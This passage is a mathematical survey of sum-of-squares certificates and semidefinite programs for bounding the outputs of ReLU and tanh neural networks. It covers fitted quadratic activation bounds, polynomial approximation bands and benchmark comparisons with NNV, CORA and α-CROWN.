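The method runs the transformer on copies of the polynomial, usually four, each with the variables in a different order. It then counts how often each monomial appears in the predictions to decide which monomials to add first.

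An incomplete basis can make the SDP infeasible for a polynomial that is SOS, so a failure before the last attempt does not show that the polynomial is not SOS. The last attempt uses the full set, so a wrong prediction adds time but does not lose a certificate. This safeguard matters because, without repair, the predictions succeeded for 85 to 95 percent of polynomials with sparse or block-diagonal Gram matrices, but failure rates reached 100 percent on the harder dense and low-rank ones.

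| Gram matrix | Variables, degree | Basis size: predicted / Newton | Seconds: predicted / Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 4, 6 | 15 / 18 | 0.23 / 0.20 |
| Sparse | 6, 20 | 73 / 233 | 7.39 / 1,606 |
| Dense | 8, 20 | 38 / 32 | 3.4 / 309 |
| Low-rank | 8, 20 | 35 / 31 | 1.03 / 301 |

The last row has the largest speed-up in the comparison, a factor of 292, even though the predicted basis there is larger than the one from the Newton polytope. The method saved time by not computing the polytope, which is slow in eight variables at degree 20. In the second row, the predicted basis is much smaller. The method also solved problems with 100 variables and degree 10 in about 18 seconds, where three established programs ran out of memory or time. All of these polynomials were synthetic, and most came from the same kind of generator as the training data, so they have small bases by construction,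 which may not be true of polynomials from real verification problems.

Certificates over a region are harder still, because these methods require the polynomial that is to be SOS as input, and here that polynomial is σ₀ = q − Σ σⱼgⱼ, which depends on the unknown multipliers. For the upper edge of ReLU, q contains only the monomials 1, x and y, and its shrunken Newton polytope contains only the monomial 1. But σ₀ is ¼(x + 1 − 2y)², which needs all three monomials in the basis. Its quadratic terms are missing from q because they cancel against those of the constraints. Choosing the basis from q alone would therefore rule out this certificate. One has to choose it from all the terms that the products σⱼgⱼ can contribute, and Pelleriti and colleagues did not test their transformer on that task.

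## Finding quadratic bounds and verifying them for smooth activations

A certificate proves a given bound, so for a trained network one first has to find bounds that are true and tight on the interval a neuron uses. Khalife and colleagues fit the coefficients of q to sample points and then try to certify the result with SOS multipliers. Smooth activation functions such as tanh need an extra step because their graphs have no exact polynomial description.

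### Fitting a candidate

The first stage divides the interval into overlapping subintervals, each containing one feature of the graph, such as a corner or a flat stretch. For each subinterval it fits one or more candidates, using three kinds of sample points:

- local samples, which lie on the graph over the subinterval
- global samples, which lie on the graph over the whole interval
- exterior samples, which lie off the graph, where the bound should fail

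A good candidate is positive at the local and global samples and negative at the exterior ones. The fit is a quadratic program in the six coefficients of q = ax² + by² + cxy + dx + ey + f:

```
minimize     (ρ/2)(a² + b² + c² + d² + e² + f²) + w₁ Σ ξⱼ + w₂ Σ ζⱼ + w₃ Σ ηⱼ

subject to   q ≥  γ − ξⱼ     at each local sample
             q ≥  γ − ζⱼ     at each global sample
             q ≤ −γ + ηⱼ     at each exterior sample
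             ξⱼ, ζⱼ, ηⱼ ≥ 0
```

The value of q at a given point is linear in the coefficients, so the program is convex and solvers handle thousands of samples easily. The program is almost the same as the one used to train a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points.

The number γ > 0 is a target margin. If it were zero, q = 0 would satisfy every constraint with an objective value of zero. There may be no quadratic that separates all the points, so the slack variables ξ, ζ and η allow q to miss the target at some samples, with a penalty. The first term of the objective keeps the coefficients small. Exterior samples just above the graph lead to an upper bound, and those just below it lead to a lower bound.

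A candidate from this program can be false because the program constrains q only at the samples, and because a slack larger than γ lets q be negative even at a sample on the graph. For tanh, Khalife and colleagues set the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to 10, 1 and 10. Missing the target at one exterior sample is then penalized as much as missing it by the same amount at ten global samples, so the solution may make q negative at a few points of the graph to exclude a point outside it.

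The second stage therefore fixes q and looks for a certificate on every piece of the graph. The verification interval may be longer than the fitting interval, which helps if the bound should also cover a larger input set. For an odd function such as tanh or saturation, it is enough to fit and verify half of the bounds. The graph contains (−x, −y) whenever it contains (x, y), so if q(x, y) ≥ 0 is a valid bound, q(−x, −y) ≥ 0 is also valid.

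### Searching for the bound and its certificate together

A certificate's equations are linear in the coefficients of q, so they could also be found by solving an SDP. All pieces of the graph would share one q, but each would have its own multipliers. Every solution would include a proof that q is a valid bound.

Such a search needs an objective, because q = 0 and q = 1 are valid bounds that exclude nothing. Ideally one would minimize the area of the set where q ≥ 0, but this area is not a convex function of q's coefficients. Two convex objectives could replace it.

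One possible objective is the integral of q over a box around the graph. The integral is linear in the coefficients of q, since the integral of each monomial over the box is a known number. The size of the coefficients must be limited, because doubling q doubles the integral without changing which points the bound excludes. A drawback is that a hugely negative q in a small part of the box can make the integral very negative, even if the bound excludes little elsewhere.

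The other objective comes from the quadratic program above. We keep its exterior samples, with their slack variables, and its penalty on large coefficients, but replace the local and global samples with the requirement that q has a certificate. Once q is below −γ at an exterior sample, lowering it further there does not improve the objective, so the objective favors excluding more points instead.

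The joint search spends no time on false candidates, but it tends to push q down until it touches the region, which leaves no room for rounding errors. With two stages, one can round the coefficients of q to short decimals before verification, so the certificate applies to exactly the bound that the network analysis will use.

### Saturation and the suspension

For unit saturation on the interval from −5 to 5, Khalife and colleagues fit upper bounds on two subintervals: −5 to −1.2, where the graph is flat, and −1.5 to −0.5, which contains the corner. The mirror images of these bounds bound the graph from below. Adding 1 − y² ≥ 0 gives five bounds.

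They apply bounds of this kind to the car suspension, whose control force saturates. The aim is to find a small invariant ellipsoid, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. For comparison, they repeat the analysis with a sector bound that they have tightened for the operating range. The objective is −log det P for the matrix P that defines the ellipsoid, and smaller values mean a smaller ellipsoid:

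| Ellipsoid | Fitted bounds | Sector bound |
|---|---|---|
| All states in the analysis | 30.95 | 41.73 |
| After projection | 9.71 | 14.60 |

If the ellipsoid has the form xᵀPx ≤ 1, its volume is proportional to the exponential of half this objective. The fitted bounds then reduce the volume by a factor of about 220 before projection and about 11 after it. Some of this gain may not come from the fit, because in this comparison the sector bound constrains the difference between the command and the saturated force, while the fitted bounds constrain the saturated force directly.

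The suspension comparison also leaves open how good five fitted bounds are, because three simple ones already describe saturation exactly:

(1 + y)(x − y) ≥ 0,  (1 − y)(y − x) ≥ 0,  1 − y² ≥ 0.

All three bounds hold on each segment of the graph. Conversely, suppose a point (x, y) satisfies them. The third gives −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. If y lies strictly between −1 and 1, the first two give x ≥ y and y ≥ x, so y = x. If y = 1, the first gives x ≥ 1, and if y = −1, the second gives x ≤ −1. The point is therefore on the graph, where every valid bound must hold, so no family of valid bounds can exclude more points than these three.

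But more bounds can still help in a proof about a network. Such a proof multiplies each bound by a constant and adds the results, so it matters which quadratics one can obtain as such sums. The earlier bound (5y − x)(x − y) ≥ 0 excludes no further point, but it does not follow from the three bounds and 25 − x² ≥ 0 with constant multipliers. To see this, take the average over the four points (5, 0.8), (5, −0.6), (−5, −0.8) and (−5, 0.6):

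| Polynomial | Average |
|---|---|
| (1 + y)(x − y) | 0 |
| (1 − y)(y − x) | 0 |
| 1 − y² | 0.5 |
| 25 − x² | 0 |
| (5y − x)(x − y) | −24.5 |

Only the last average is negative, so no such certificate exists. Judging a family only by the area it leaves over can therefore underrate some of its members.

### A band around a smooth curve

For an activation function φ that is not piecewise polynomial, the fit works as before, because it only needs sample points. The verification needs polynomials. Khalife and colleagues therefore replace φ by a polynomial p and a number ε such that

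|φ(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε  for every x in the interval,

and verify q on the band of all points with |y − p(x)| ≤ ε. Every point of the graph lies in this band, so a bound that holds on the band also holds on the graph. This argument requires a proven ε. An error estimated from samples would bring back the problem of the first stage.

The band makes the verification harder, because q must now be nonnegative at points near the graph too. To see how much room it needs, write w = y − p(x) for the height above the middle of the band. Then

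q = r(x) + w·s(x) + bw²,

where r(x) = q(x, p(x)) is the value of q on the middle curve and s(x) = cx + e + 2bp(x) is the rate at which q changes with y there. Since w lies between −ε and ε, the bound holds on the whole band if

r(x) ≥ |s(x)|ε + |b|ε²

throughout the interval. This is where the target margin from the first stage becomes useful. For tanh it is 0.01, and the approximation errors turn out to be about a thousand times smaller.

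A bound that touches the graph has no such room. Suppose q is nonnegative on the band and zero at a point strictly inside it. That point is a local minimum, so the gradient of q is zero there and q equals its second-order terms around the point. These terms are nonnegative in every direction, so q is nonnegative on the whole plane and excludes nothing. Therefore, every useful bound that touches the graph inside the band fails the test, however small ε is.

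For example, the sector bound y(x − y) ≥ 0 touches the graph of tanh at the origin. If p(0) = 0, the band contains the point (0, ε), where the bound fails because y(x − y) equals −ε². Such a bound needs either a small added constant or a different proof. The sector bound holds for tanh because its slope is always between 0 and 1. Similarly, 1 − y² ≥ 0 holds because tanh stays between −1 and 1, and Khalife and colleagues add it to their family of bounds without an SOS check.

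### tanh from −20 to 20

A single polynomial of moderate degree approximates tanh badly on such a long interval, because the function is steep near zero and almost constant elsewhere. Khalife and colleagues divide the interval into ten parts. On the two tails, from −20 to −6 and from 6 to 20, they use constants. If the constant is 1 on the right-hand tail, the error is at most

1 − tanh 6 = 2/(e¹² + 1) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

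The breakpoints 0, ±1, ±2.5, ±4 and ±6 divide the rest into eight inner intervals. On each one, they use a Chebyshev interpolant of degree seven. This is the polynomial that agrees with tanh at eight points, which are closer together near the ends of the interval to keep the largest error small. If the interval has length L and the eighth derivative of tanh is at most M in absolute value on it, the standard remainder formula gives

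|tanh x − p(x)| ≤ 2 · (L/4)⁸ · M / 8!

To find M, write t = tanh x. The derivative of t is 1 − t², so differentiating a polynomial P(t) with respect to x gives (1 − t²)P′(t). After eight steps, starting from t itself, this yields the eighth derivative:

7936t − 56320t³ + 129024t⁵ − 120960t⁷ + 40320t⁹.

On the interval from 0 to 1, its largest absolute value is about 1,224, at x ≈ 0.25. With L = 1 the formula gives

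2 · (1/4)⁸ · 1224 / 40320 ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻⁷.

We must also round the coefficients of p to finitely many digits, and ε has to include this error. Rounding all eight coefficients to ten decimal places adds at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on this interval. Without the division into parts, L would be 40, and the same formula would give an error bound of about six million.

The bounds from the fit have coefficients that are awkward to check by hand, so take a simpler candidate of the same kind. The saturation bound (1 + y)(x − y) ≥ 0 is false for tanh at negative x, but it fails by at most about 0.061, near x = −1.23. Adding a slightly larger constant gives

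q = (1 + y)(x − y) + 0.07 ≥ 0.

Here b = −1 and s(x) = x − 1 − 2p(x). The table compares q on the left half of the graph with the margin the band requires, where S is the largest value of |s(x)| on each part. The term |b|ε² is too small to matter.

| Interval | M | ε | Room required, about Sε | Smallest q on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1,224 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.013 |
| −2.5 to −1 | 277 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0090 |
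| −4 to −2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.050 |
| −6 to −4 | 0.16 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.068 |
| −20 to −6 | constant | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.070 |

For x ≥ 0, both factors of (1 + y)(x − y) are nonnegative on the graph, so q is at least 0.07 there. The bound therefore passes on all ten parts. The tail needs the largest margin because s contains x and reaches −19 at x = −20.

Together with its mirror image and 1 − y² ≥ 0, this bound restricts y to between 0.832 and 1 at x = 1.25, where tanh is 0.848. The sector bound and 1 − y² ≥ 0 alone allow any y from 0 to 1 there. Near the origin, the new pair is looser than the sector bound, because it allows y as large as 0.066 at x = 0. The constant 0.07 could also be reduced. On the band, it can be within about 10⁻⁵ of the value at which q touches the graph, so the approximation makes the bound almost no looser.

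Khalife and colleagues verified a family of nine quadratic bounds for tanh. Using 5,000 global samples, they fitted upper bounds on the subintervals [−4, −1.5] and [−2, 0] and lower bounds on [−2, −0.7] and [−1.2, −0.5]. The mirror images of these four bounds give four more, and the ninth is 1 − y² ≥ 0. The same nine bounds apply to every tanh neuron in their network benchmarks, as long as its preactivation stays between −20 and 20.

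### Why the certificate reaches degree 14

On an inner interval from l to u, describe the band by the two inequalities

ε² − (y − p(x))² ≥ 0,  (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0.

Suppose b is negative, as in the example, and the band has a constant multiplier λ. The coefficient of y² in σ₀ must be nonnegative, and the second inequality does not contain y, so the term by² in q must come from −λ(y − p(x))². This requires λ ≥ |b|. When p has degree seven, the same product contains −λp(x)², whose leading term is a negative multiple of x¹⁴. Since q has no x¹⁴ term, and the multiplier of (x − l)(u − x) can only add another negative multiple of x¹⁴ at this degree, σ₀ must cancel it. So σ₀ has degree 14 even though q is quadratic and the band's multiplier is constant.

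This degree is also enough. Let S again be the largest value of |s(x)| on the interval, and put μ = S/(2ε) and λ = μ − b. Then

q = μ(y − p + s/(2μ))² + λ(ε² − (y − p)²) + R(x),

where R = r − λε² − s²/(4μ) collects what is left over. Expanding the right-hand side with w = y − p gives r + ws + bw², which is q. Since s² ≤ S², the polynomial R is at least r − Sε − |b|ε². If q has the room computed above, R is nonnegative on the interval. It is a polynomial of degree 14 in x alone, so by the Markov–Lukács theorem

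R = τ₀ + (x − l)(u − x)τ₁,

where τ₀ and τ₁ are SOS of degree at most 14 and 12. This completes the certificate.

It also shows that the squares in σ₀ need only the monomials y and 1, x, …, x⁷, so a 9×9 Gram matrix can replace the full 36×36 one. With matrices this small, even a joint search for q and its certificates on all ten parts would have only about 600 unknowns. On the tails, p is constant, and all multipliers can be constants too.

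Khalife and colleagues write the band as two inequalities, ε − w ≥ 0 and ε + w ≥ 0, whose product is the inequality used here. As with the two descriptions of an interval, using the factors instead of the product raises the degree. The band multipliers change from constants to multiples of (ε + w)² and (ε − w)², which have degree 14 in x. The paper does not state which multiplier degrees they used, and refers to a code repository for the verification scripts.

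### Sector bounds for smooth activations

Most work on networks with smooth activations uses sector bounds, which say that the graph lies between two lines that cross at a point. A sector bound is a product of two affine functions, so it uses only some of the freedom in the six coefficients. For the smooth sigmoid, Newton and Papachristodoulou give the example

(y − 0.5)(0.25x + 0.5 − y) ≥ 0.

At x = 4 this allows any y from 0.5 to 1.5, while the sigmoid is about 0.98. A single sector is narrow near the point where its lines cross and wide farther away. They therefore use two carefully positioned sectors for the sigmoid and for tanh. These follow the curve much better but double the number of inequalities for each neuron.

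One can also adapt a single sector to the interval. Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning with Safety and L^2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control*, compute preactivation limits by interval arithmetic and derive the slopes of the two lines from them. For tanh between −u and u, the steeper line has slope 1 and the flatter one can have slope tanh(u)/u, which gives

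(y − x·tanh(u)/u)(x − y) ≥ 0.

How well this works depends on the interval. With u = 20 the lower slope is only 0.05, so at x = 1.25 the sector together with 1 − y² ≥ 0 allows y between 0.0625 and 1. The example bound, its mirror image and 1 − y² ≥ 0 gave 0.832 to 1. With u = 1.25 the lower slope is 0.68, and the comparison at x = 0.6, where tanh is 0.537, is much closer:

| Bounds | Range of y at x = 0.6 |
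|---|---|
| Sector for −1.25 to 1.25 | 0.407 to 0.600 |
| Example bound and its mirror image | 0.468 to 0.643 |
| All of them together | 0.468 to 0.600 |

General quadratics thus help most when the preactivations range widely. On short intervals, a local sector is nearly as good and needs no fitting, polynomial approximation or SDP verification.

### Activations that are semialgebraic by design

Another approach is to change the activation function itself. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose semialgebraic substitutes for tanh and for softplus, the function ln(1 + eˣ), which is a smooth version of ReLU. For a constant c > 0 they are

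- softplus substitute: y = x/2 + √(c + x²/4)
- tanh substitute: y = cx / √(1 + c²x²)

The constant c can differ between the two. Both substitutes are smooth and increasing, and they approach the same limiting lines as the originals.

The graph of the softplus substitute consists of exactly the points with

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y(y − x) = c.

To derive the equation, move x/2 to the left-hand side of the formula and square. This is the description of ReLU with c in place of 0, so it is still quadratic. For the tanh substitute, squaring gives an equation of degree four:

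xy ≥ 0,  y²(1 + c²x²) = c²x².

The inequality xy ≥ 0 selects the branch on which y has the same sign as x.

A network trained with these functions has an exact polynomial description that needs no fitted bounds, bands or preactivation intervals. Substituting them into a network that already uses tanh would change its output, so the proof would apply to a different network. With c = 1, the substitute has the same slope as tanh at the origin, but it approaches 1 much more slowly and differs from tanh by up to 0.074. The best choice of c, about 1.17, reduces the largest difference to about 0.044.

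Detailleur and colleagues therefore also describe the true tanh by means of the substitute. They add a variable δ for the difference between the two functions and require

x(y − δ) ≥ 0,  δ² ≤ Δ,  (y − δ)²(1 + c²x²) = c²x².

For c = 1.17, Δ has to be about 0.002, the square of the largest difference. The resulting band covers the whole real line with a single polynomial equation, so it doesn't require preactivation limits. But its errors can be thousands of times larger than those of the ten-part approximation, and it adds one variable per neuron and an equation of degree four. Detailleur and colleagues leave a closer study of this use to later work.

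### Certificates with continuous multipliers

A certificate could also avoid approximation by allowing multipliers that are not polynomials. Kim and colleagues prove a version of Putinar's theorem for continuous functions. If g and f₁, …, fₖ are continuous and g is strictly positive wherever every fᵢ ≥ 0, then

g = t₀² + t₁²f₁ + … + tₖ²fₖ

with continuous, strictly positive functions tᵢ. The region need not be bounded. For tanh one can take the single constraint −(y − tanh x)² ≥ 0, which describes the graph exactly. A second theorem covers bounds that touch the region. It multiplies g by the square of a continuous function that is zero exactly where g is zero. So even the sector bound has a certificate of this kind, although it fails on every band.

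However, the theorem does not provide a way to search for bounds or test them. Its multipliers are fixed formulas in g and the fᵢ, with no unknown coefficients for an SDP to determine. One can write them down for any g, but the identity is correct only if the bound is true. Without constraints, for example, the formula is t₀ = √|g|, and g = t₀² holds at a point exactly when g ≥ 0 there, so checking the certificate is the same task as checking the bound. Kim and colleagues note that their results on the length of these formulas do not help to decide whether g is positive on the region, which may itself be hard.

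## Combining verified bounds into a statement about a network

A safety requirement usually concerns the network's output, but a verified bound on tanh or ReLU covers only one neuron. The SDP outlined in the first section adds up weighted neuron bounds to obtain a statement about the output. This SDP comes from *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019).

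### The network SDP

Let u be the network's input vector and z its output vector. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the preactivation and postactivation of neuron i, with the neurons of all layers numbered from 1 to n.

1. Stack the inputs, all postactivations and the constant 1 into one vector ξ = (u, y₁, …, yₙ, 1). Each preactivation is a weighted sum of entries of ξ, so the network's weights give a matrix Eᵢ with three rows such that (xᵢ, yᵢ, 1) = Eᵢξ.
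2. Write each verified bound on neuron i as a 3×3 matrix Q. In terms of ξ it becomes ξᵀ(EᵢᵀQEᵢ)ξ ≥ 0. Each bound on each neuron gets its own multiplier λ ≥ 0.
3. Describe the input set. If the input uₖ ranges from l to h, then (uₖ − l)(h − uₖ) ≥ 0, which is again an inequality ξᵀPₖξ ≥ 0. It gets a multiplier τₖ ≥ 0.
4. Choose a direction a and state the claim aᵀz ≤ b. The output is an affine function of the last layer's postactivations, so aᵀz − b = ξᵀSξ for a matrix S in which b appears only in the last diagonal entry.
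5. Minimize b, subject to the condition that the matrix

M = Σ τₖPₖ + Σ λEᵢᵀQEᵢ + S

is negative semidefinite.

The multipliers and b enter M linearly, so this is an SDP. For a network with 40 inputs and 384 neurons, M has 425 rows. With nine bounds per neuron, there are 3,456 multipliers for the neurons and 40 for the inputs.

To see what kind of proof this is, multiply M by ξ from both sides and rearrange:

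b − aᵀz = −ξᵀMξ + Σ τₖpₖ(u) + Σ λq(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where pₖ and q are the input constraints and the neuron bounds. Because −M is positive semidefinite, the first term is a sum of squares of affine functions of the inputs and postactivations. It is the σ₀ of an SOS certificate, and the numbers τₖ and λ are its constant multipliers. The network SDP is therefore the S-procedure, applied to a region that the neuron bounds and the input constraints describe.

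The tanh bounds of Khalife and colleagues hold for preactivations from −20 to 20, so one must first use bound propagation to show that every preactivation stays in that range.

If the SDP cannot prove a true claim, the neuron bounds may be too loose, so that some ξ the network never produces satisfies them all but violates the claim. If no such ξ exists, the constant multipliers are too weak.

Solving the SDP once bounds the output in one direction, and solving it for several directions encloses all outputs in a polytope. The claim to be checked can also be any other quadratic inequality in u and z, in which case the SDP combines quadratic bounds on single neurons into a quadratic bound on the relation of the whole network.

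Fazlyab and colleagues use output bounds to study a control loop. A network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons controls an unstable system with two state variables, and two extra ReLU layers keep the control input within its limits. If the polytope that bounds all possible next states lies inside the box of current states, the system can never leave that box. The largest box for which they could prove this spans −0.65 to 0.65 in each state variable, whereas the system's limits are −5 and 5.

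### Adding two certificates

Take one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons with preactivations x and −x. Their sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so it is at most 1. To prove this from bounds on the neurons, we use the earlier certificate for the upper edge of ReLU, once as it stands and once with −x in place of x:

(x + 1)/2 − y₁ = ¼(x + 1 − 2y₁)² + y₁(x − y₁) + ¼(1 − x²)

(1 − x)/2 − y₂ = ¼(1 − x − 2y₂)² + y₂(−x − y₂) + ¼(1 − x²)

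On the left-hand side of the sum, x cancels:

1 − y₁ − y₂ = ¼(x + 1 − 2y₁)² + ¼(1 − x − 2y₂)² + y₁(x − y₁) + y₂(−x − y₂) + ½(1 − x²).

This is a solution of the network SDP with b = 1. The two sector bounds have multiplier 1, and the input constraint has multiplier ½. With ξ = (x, y₁, y₂, 1), the matrix is

```
       [ −½    ½   −½    0 ]
M  =   [  ½   −1    0    ½ ]
       [ −½    0   −1    ½ ]
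       [  0    ½    ½   −½ ]
```

Its eigenvalues are −3/2, −3/2, 0 and 0, so it is negative semidefinite.

Interval arithmetic would only prove that the sum is at most 2, because it does not use the fact that the two neurons share an input and cannot both output 1. Linear bounds retain the dependence on x, so they also give an upper bound of 1.

Adding separate bounds is exact here because both upper edges touch their graphs at the same inputs, −1 and 1. In the earlier example of two identical neurons, the upper edge of y₁ touches its graph at −1 and 1, but the lower bound y₂ ≥ x/2 touches only at 0. Constant multipliers could therefore prove only y₁ − y₂ ≤ ½, although the difference is always 0.

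### Looser bounds in deeper networks

In a deep network, such losses accumulate from layer to layer. Fazlyab and colleagues measured this on random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, where each input could vary by 0.2 in either direction. They compared the SDP with a mixed-integer program, which finds the true maximum, and with a linear program. The table gives the average upper bounds over 100 networks for each depth:

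| Hidden layers | True maximum | Network SDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 50.60 |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 3,004.9 |

With two layers, the SDP bound is 24% above the true maximum, and the linear program's bound is almost four times the maximum. For deeper networks, the two bounds can only be compared with each other, and the ratio of the linear program's bound to the SDP bound grows to almost 14. The SDP's running time grew from 0.8 seconds for one layer to 165 seconds for five, while the linear program took almost no time.

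These SDPs could also use slope constraints, which link pairs of neurons. Removing the constraints between neurons in the same layer did not loosen the bounds, but the constraints between layers tightened them considerably. This is consistent with the networks' random weights, which rarely make two neurons in a layer similar. Constraints within a layer could matter more in a trained network with near-duplicate neurons, like those in the two-neuron example.

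### Random tanh networks

Khalife and colleagues tested how much fitted and verified bounds improve the output bounds of tanh networks. They used 27 architectures with two outputs, combining 10, 20 or 40 inputs with two, four or six hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. They generated 100 networks with random weights for each architecture. Every input ranged from −1 to 1. They applied the nine verified bounds from the previous section to each neuron.

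They compared the resulting output intervals with those from four other methods:

- the same SDP with a generic description of tanh, consisting of the sector bound y(x − y) ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0
- NNV, which propagates star sets, a flexible representation of sets by linear constraints
- CORA, which propagates zonotopes, the images of cubes under affine maps
- α-CROWN, which propagates linear upper and lower bounds and adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent

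The table shows the average width of the other methods' intervals relative to those from the verified bounds, for five of the architectures. A positive number means the other method's intervals are wider on average, and so worse.

| Inputs | Hidden layers × width | Generic SDP | NNV | CORA | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 16 | +72.4% | +35.7% | +15.8% | −1.5% |
| 10 | 6 × 16 | +94.7% | +57.2% | +10.7% | −24.5% |
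| 10 | 6 × 64 | +87.7% | +82.8% | +22.4% | +10.1% |
| 40 | 2 × 64 | +73.0% | +65.4% | +22.7% | +18.7% |
| 40 | 6 × 64 | +84.4% | +87.6% | +29.1% | +24.8% |

Over all 27 architectures, the generic description gave intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider than the verified bounds did. NNV's were 35.5% to 103.8% wider and CORA's 10.0% to 36.4% wider. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were 7.9% narrower on average and up to 24.5% narrower. With 64 neurons per layer, they were wider for every depth and number of inputs, by up to 26.6%.

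This may be because α-CROWN fits its lines to each neuron's range, while the SDP uses the same nine bounds for every neuron. In wide layers, the errors of many separate linear bounds add up, and the SDP can balance these errors against each other through the squares in σ₀.

The verified bounds are slow to use, however. For the largest networks, with 384 neurons, the average times per network were:

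| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| SDP with nine verified bounds | 378.0 |
| SDP with two generic bounds | 17.6 |
| NNV | 22.3 |
| α-CROWN | 21.7 |
| CORA | 0.12 |

The matrix M has the same size in both SDPs, so the difference between 17.6 and 378 seconds comes from the number of multipliers. The slower SDP takes about 21 times as long, but its output intervals are 46% narrower. On the smallest networks, with 32 neurons, the SDP with verified bounds took 0.59 seconds and α-CROWN took 3.35.

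These times are only roughly comparable because Khalife and colleagues ran α-CROWN on a cloud GPU and everything else in MATLAB on a desktop processor. The generic description is a weak baseline because it ignores the range of each neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues had already suggested adapting the sectors to that range, which might achieve part of the reported gain without any fitting.

### A trained controller

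Random weights may also exaggerate the differences between methods. The one trained tanh network in the comparison is an aircraft controller with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. Khalife and colleagues bounded its outputs in 360 directions. The SDP bounds were on average 6.4% tighter than NNV's and 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's.

For random networks with the same hidden layers, NNV's intervals were 65% to 69% wider in the architectures above, and α-CROWN's were up to 19% wider. The advantage seems much smaller on the trained network, though the comparison there is of individual bounds rather than interval widths.

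Computing all 360 bounds took 28.5 seconds, or 0.08 seconds per bound, compared with a total of 18.6 seconds for NNV, 3.6 for α-CROWN and 0.19 for CORA. Random networks with equally large hidden layers needed between 2.7 and 4.4 seconds per bound. The paper does not explain this difference, but the directions are independent, so solving for them in parallel could account for some of it.

Khalife and colleagues also confirmed the controller's bounds with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that extends α-CROWN by splitting the problem into cases. This makes the bounds more trustworthy and shows that α,β-CROWN can prove bounds at least this tight if given the values to check.

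### Narrowing the range of each neuron

Quadratic constraints describe ReLU exactly, so fitted bounds would exclude no additional input-output pairs. For ReLU networks, better output bounds come from constraints that link neurons and from more precise ranges for each neuron.

If a preactivation x lies between l and h, we can add the quadratic bound (x − l)(h − x) ≥ 0 to the SDP, and a similar one for the postactivation. The range can also let us remove a neuron from the problem, which is called pruning. If h ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0, so we can delete it. If l ≥ 0, it always copies its input, so we can replace yᵢ with the weighted sum xᵢ. Only unstable neurons, whose range includes both signs, need a ReLU description. Pruning makes M smaller and tightens the bounds, because the pruned neurons' outputs are now described exactly instead of relaxed.

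Interval bound propagation finds such ranges quickly, but they become too wide in deep networks because it treats the neurons in a layer as independent. Suppose the two neurons with outputs y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x) feed a third neuron with preactivation y₁ + y₂ − 1.5. Interval arithmetic allows both outputs to be 1, so the preactivation seems to range from −1.5 to 0.5 and the third neuron seems unstable. The certificate above shows that y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, so the preactivation never exceeds −0.5 and we can delete the neuron.

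Khalife and colleagues apply this idea layer by layer, which they call polytope propagation:

1. Choose a set of directions for the postactivations of the current layer, and solve one network SDP for each direction. The resulting bounds define a polytope that contains every postactivation vector the layer can produce.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, find the smallest and largest preactivation over this polytope by linear programming.
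3. Intersect the result with the interval from interval propagation, prune the neurons that turn out to be stable, and continue with the next layer.

The minimal choice of directions bounds each neuron from above and below. This would not be enough in the three-neuron example, because interval arithmetic already uses exactly these bounds, 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1. The useful direction is (1, 1). One systematic way to find it is to include sums and differences of all pairs of neurons. The other is to take the main singular vectors of the next layer's weight matrix, which are the directions that layer amplifies most. In the example, this matrix is the single row (1, 1), so its singular vector points in the useful direction.

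Each further direction requires another SDP. The ranges stay valid on any subset of the input set, so computing them once is enough.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 ReLU networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which score five possible manoeuvres. Khalife and colleagues compared three versions of the SDP on the input set of a standard test property, called φ₁:

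- the exact ReLU description with ranges from interval propagation
- the same, with additional repeated-ReLU constraints that link the neurons within blocks of up to ten
- the same again, with ranges from polytope propagation

The table shows the average interval width for the first output. The ratios for the other four outputs are similar. The SDP time is the average solver time per bound multiplied by ten, since each network has five outputs with two bounds each.

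| Method | Average width | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| SDP with blocks and polytope propagation | 93.1 | 43 minutes, plus the propagation |
| SDP with blocks | 128.2 | 40 minutes |
| SDP with exact description only | 182.2 | 83 seconds |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 seconds |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 seconds |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 seconds |

The version without blocks halves the width of α-CROWN's interval and takes 8.3 seconds per bound. Adding the blocks narrows the interval by another 30% but raises the time to 239 seconds per bound. Polytope propagation narrows it by a further 27% and takes 258 seconds per output bound. Preparation is also slow, since the SDP for one direction takes 0.03 seconds in the first layer and 14.2 seconds in the sixth. The sixth layer could take more than 20 minutes without parallel computation, because the upper and lower limits of 50 neurons require up to a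 hundred directions.

The propagation narrowed the neurons' ranges by 39.3% in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% in the sixth, compared with interval propagation. When Khalife and colleagues added pairwise directions, the reduction in the deepest layer reached 96% to 98%. So the ranges from interval propagation in that layer consist mostly of values the neurons cannot take, and showing this depends mainly on computing time.

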